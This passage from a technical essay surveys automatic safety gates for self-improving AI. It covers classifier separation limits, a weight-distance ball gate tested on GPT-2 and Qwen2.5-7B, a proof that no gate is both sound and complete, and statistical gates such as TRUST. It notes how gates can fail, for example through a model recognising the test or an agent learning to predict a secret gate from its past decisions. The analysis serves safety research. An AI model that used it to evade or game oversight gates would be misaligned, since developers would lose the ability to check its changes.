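The developer expects *N* changes and sets a total risk *B*, which is the sum over all steps of the probability of accepting an unsafe change. Spreading the risk evenly works best, since each further increase in risk at one step gains fewer safe acceptances. If *Z* is a standard normal variable, the threshold *z* must satisfy P(*Z* > *z*) = *B*/*N*, and the most safe changes the gate can be expected to accept is

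*N* × P(*Z* > *z* − Δ).

For a million steps and a total risk of 1, the risk per step is one in a million, which puts the threshold at 4.753. With a separation of 1, a safe change passes if its random deviation exceeds 3.753, which has a probability of 0.0000872. The ceiling is therefore about 87 acceptances in a million steps. The ceiling assumes that every proposal is safe, while the total risk of 1 is the expected number of false acceptances if every proposal is unsafe. If half the proposals are safe and half are unsafe, both numbers halve.

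The ceiling depends heavily on the separation. The table applies the same formula to other values.

| Separation Δ | Most safe changes accepted in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 226,000 |

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, measured separations between 0.06 and 0.09 for three simulated robots. In a separate obstacle-avoidance task, all 18 classifiers tested on a small steering network failed. One classified its training examples perfectly but still accepted many unsafe changes, and another rejected every change after step 42.

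But these classifiers mostly judged the network's weights, or simple summaries of them, without running the changed network on the task. Testing behaviour should separate safe from unsafe changes much better, so the ceiling of 87 applies to weak tests and isn't a fixed limit on outcome-defined bounds. If the overlap comes only from sampling noise, the separation grows with the square root of the number of test questions, so 16 times as many questions raise it from 1 to 4. More questions don't help when the overlap has another cause, such as a model that recognises the test.

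An input-defined bound can also raise the ceiling. Scrivens notes that his limits may not apply if a developer restricts changes in advance so that safe and unsafe ones no longer overlap. Even an imperfect restriction helps. Suppose it blocks 99% of unsafe changes and no safe ones, and the remaining unsafe changes have the same spread of scores as before. The classifier can then accept those changes at 100 times the previous rate for the same total risk, which raises the ceiling at a separation of 1 from 87 to about 3,300.

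### A ball around a safe model

The second gate uses distance. Let *θ*₀ be the weights of a model known to be safe, and let *m* be its margin, meaning how far its behaviour is from the nearest unsafe behaviour. Suppose that moving the weights by one unit can change the behaviour by at most *L*, the model's sensitivity. The gate accepts new weights *θ* when

|*θ* − *θ*₀| < *m*/*L*.

Behaviour can then change by less than *L* × *m*/*L* = *m*, so it can't cross into the unsafe region. The condition describes a ball of radius *m*/*L* around the safe model. Unlike a plain cap on weight changes, it also includes a limit on how steeply behaviour can change.

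The distance check works like an input-defined bound, because nobody has to test the changed model, and the training software can keep the weights inside the ball. But the size of the ball depends on an outcome measurement. The developer must define what counts as unsafe, measure the margin of the starting model and know an upper limit on its sensitivity.

When training reaches the edge of the ball, the developer can test the model again and draw a new ball around it. A slow decline then reduces the margin and shrinks the next ball, whereas HarnessX's moving baseline let losses accumulate unnoticed. In one of Scrivens's five runs with a simulated robot arm, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls. In another, the gate accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. A correct limit on sensitivity would have prevented this, so the estimated limit was probably too low.

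Scrivens contrasts the classifier's 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for the ball, but the second figure assumes changes small enough for half of them to fall inside the ball. For the steering network, the ball's radius was 0.0073, and a typical change in the classifier experiments was about 21 times that size. The ball accepted essentially no changes this large. It accepted 500 out of 500 only after Scrivens made the changes 30 times smaller. All 500 were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well.

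### The ball on language models

Scrivens also tried the ball on GPT-2, a 124-million-weight model, with a rank-4 adapter of 147,456 numbers. He counted a model as unsafe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was above 32.6, twice the fine-tuned model's 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it. The gate accepted 50 of the 142 safe changes, or 35%, and no unsafe ones.

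The result provides little evidence about the formula for the radius, because Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the adapter's weights. The formula gives a radius of about 97, from the margin of 16.31 and an estimated sensitivity of 0.168. If any of the eight unsafe changes lay less than 97 from the centre, the estimated sensitivity was too low and the uncapped ball would have contained unsafe models.

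The estimate is probably low. Scrivens tested 100 random directions and multiplied the result by 5 for safety. In a space of 147,456 dimensions, a small change in a random direction typically has only 1/384 of the effect of an equal change in the steepest direction (384 is the square root of 147,456). Even the largest of 100 random probes would usually show less than 1% of the steepest slope, so a factor of 5 is far too small. Training also follows slopes rather than moving in random directions.

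A larger experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, with ten adversarial prompts as the safety test. Of 200 fine-tuning steps, Scrivens accepted 158 on distance alone and tested the model at the other 42, with no failures. He then repeated the run with 50 prompts. The distance check accepted 151 steps, but the model failed the test at 20 of the other 49 and again at the end of training. The radius may partly explain these failures, because Scrivens calculated it with a margin of 1.0, although a score of 0.98 out of 1 already counted as unsafe.

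Scrivens has a proven limit on sensitivity for networks of up to 17,408 weights, but at that size the ball's radius is only 0.00003. He says that calculating such a limit for a large language model is an open problem. His illustrative calculation for a model with Qwen's dimensions allows about two fine-tuning steps before the next full safety test. Even with a proven limit, the ball would protect only against behaviour that the developer has defined as unsafe.

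### Why no gate is perfect

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic gate could always be right. They treat the current system and its proposed replacement as computer programs, and require the gate to finish and give an answer. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

No gate can be both sound and complete for all programs. To prove this, suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program, *p*, prints 0. The new program, *q*, contains a copy of the gate and uses it to check whether the gate would accept the change from *p* to *q*. If the gate would accept, *q* prints 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better than *p* and is not sound. If the gate would reject, *q* prints 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement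 and is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

Adding randomness to the gate doesn't avoid the theorem. If a random gate always finishes and errs at most a third of the time, a deterministic program could try every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer, and the theorem rules that program out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an agent to build *q*, but *q* still exists. An agent can also learn to predict a secret gate from its past decisions, which is another reason to limit attempts and feedback. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, but the person may still be wrong.

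Few training changes would contain a copy of the gate. For a developer, the theorem mainly means that no automatic reviewer can judge arbitrary code correctly in every case. A gate could still work well on the changes agents actually propose.

### Restrictions that bring a guarantee back

A guarantee becomes possible again if the developer limits the problem. Moser and colleagues give each program at most *T* steps to finish its task and limit both the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The gate can then run every proposal to the time limit, so it always finds a program that beats the current score if the list contains one, and never picks one that doesn't. The self-referring program *q* no longer works, because it can't run the gate within *T* steps.

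The cap on proposals is an input-defined bound, and the comparison of scores is an outcome-defined one. The guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, so the true score can fall with every accepted change, as this example with six tasks shows.

| Accepted changes | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
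| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes one slow success fast and turns another into a failure, so the measured score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. The example involves no deliberate cheating. Tests of language models similarly limit task length, and Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

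Restricting what the agent can write removes the need to judge some programs. Lu (2026) proves this in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* for small logic programs arranged as a tree, in which each node combines two inputs with AND, OR or XOR. Suppose there are four inputs and the agent may edit the two lower nodes but not the top one, which is AND. The agent then cannot produce a program that outputs 1 exactly when the first two inputs are both 1 or the last two are both 1. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, the program should output 1, but the second lower node receives two zeros and outputs 0 under any of the three operations, so the top node also outputs 0.

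A more skilful agent can't exceed this limit. In the eight-input version with every node editable, Lu found that feedback from failed attempts cut the average search from 1,094 checks to about 10 but didn't change the set of 2,187 functions the agent could reach. When the agent could edit only the lowest nodes, it could reach 81. Such a clean proof is rarely possible for a training pipeline, because edits to a code file like autoresearch's can change almost anything. To rule out a behaviour, the agent's edits would have to be much more restricted, for example to a fixed menu of settings, and we would need to know which settings produce that behaviour.

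### The cost of avoiding false acceptances

A gate can be sound if it is allowed to be incomplete. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after finding a formal proof that the change will help. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements. Such a proof also usually doesn't exist for a neural network. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the probability of ever accepting a change that doesn't help.

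That limit is very strict in practice. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared gates for changes to an agent's harness, using 200 validation examples for each task. Over 30 runs of 30 rounds each, one version of the statistical Gödel machine accepted no changes and another accepted three. A gate that accepted any higher score improved the agents by 23.6 points on average, but 46% of the changes it accepted were not real improvements.

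The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of harmful changes among those accepted, instead of the chance of accepting even one. Only 2.8% of the changes it accepted were not improvements, and the average gain was slightly larger, at 24.8 points. It still rejected at least about four in five useful changes in every setting. TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower performance by 10 points or more.

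Even that guarantee depends on an assumption about how much repeated use of the validation examples inflates scores. Gao and colleagues chose the size of the correction for this inflation by hand. In one setting, 23% of the changes accepted without the correction were not improvements, compared with none of those accepted with the strongest correction they tried. TRUST is also purely outcome-defined, so it does not limit what the agent may edit.

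All the statistical guarantees in these papers concern performance on a particular distribution of tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) notes that an accepted change can alter the distribution on which the system is judged. It corrects its tests for this shift but does not prove that the combined method is safe when the agent chooses its own proposals.
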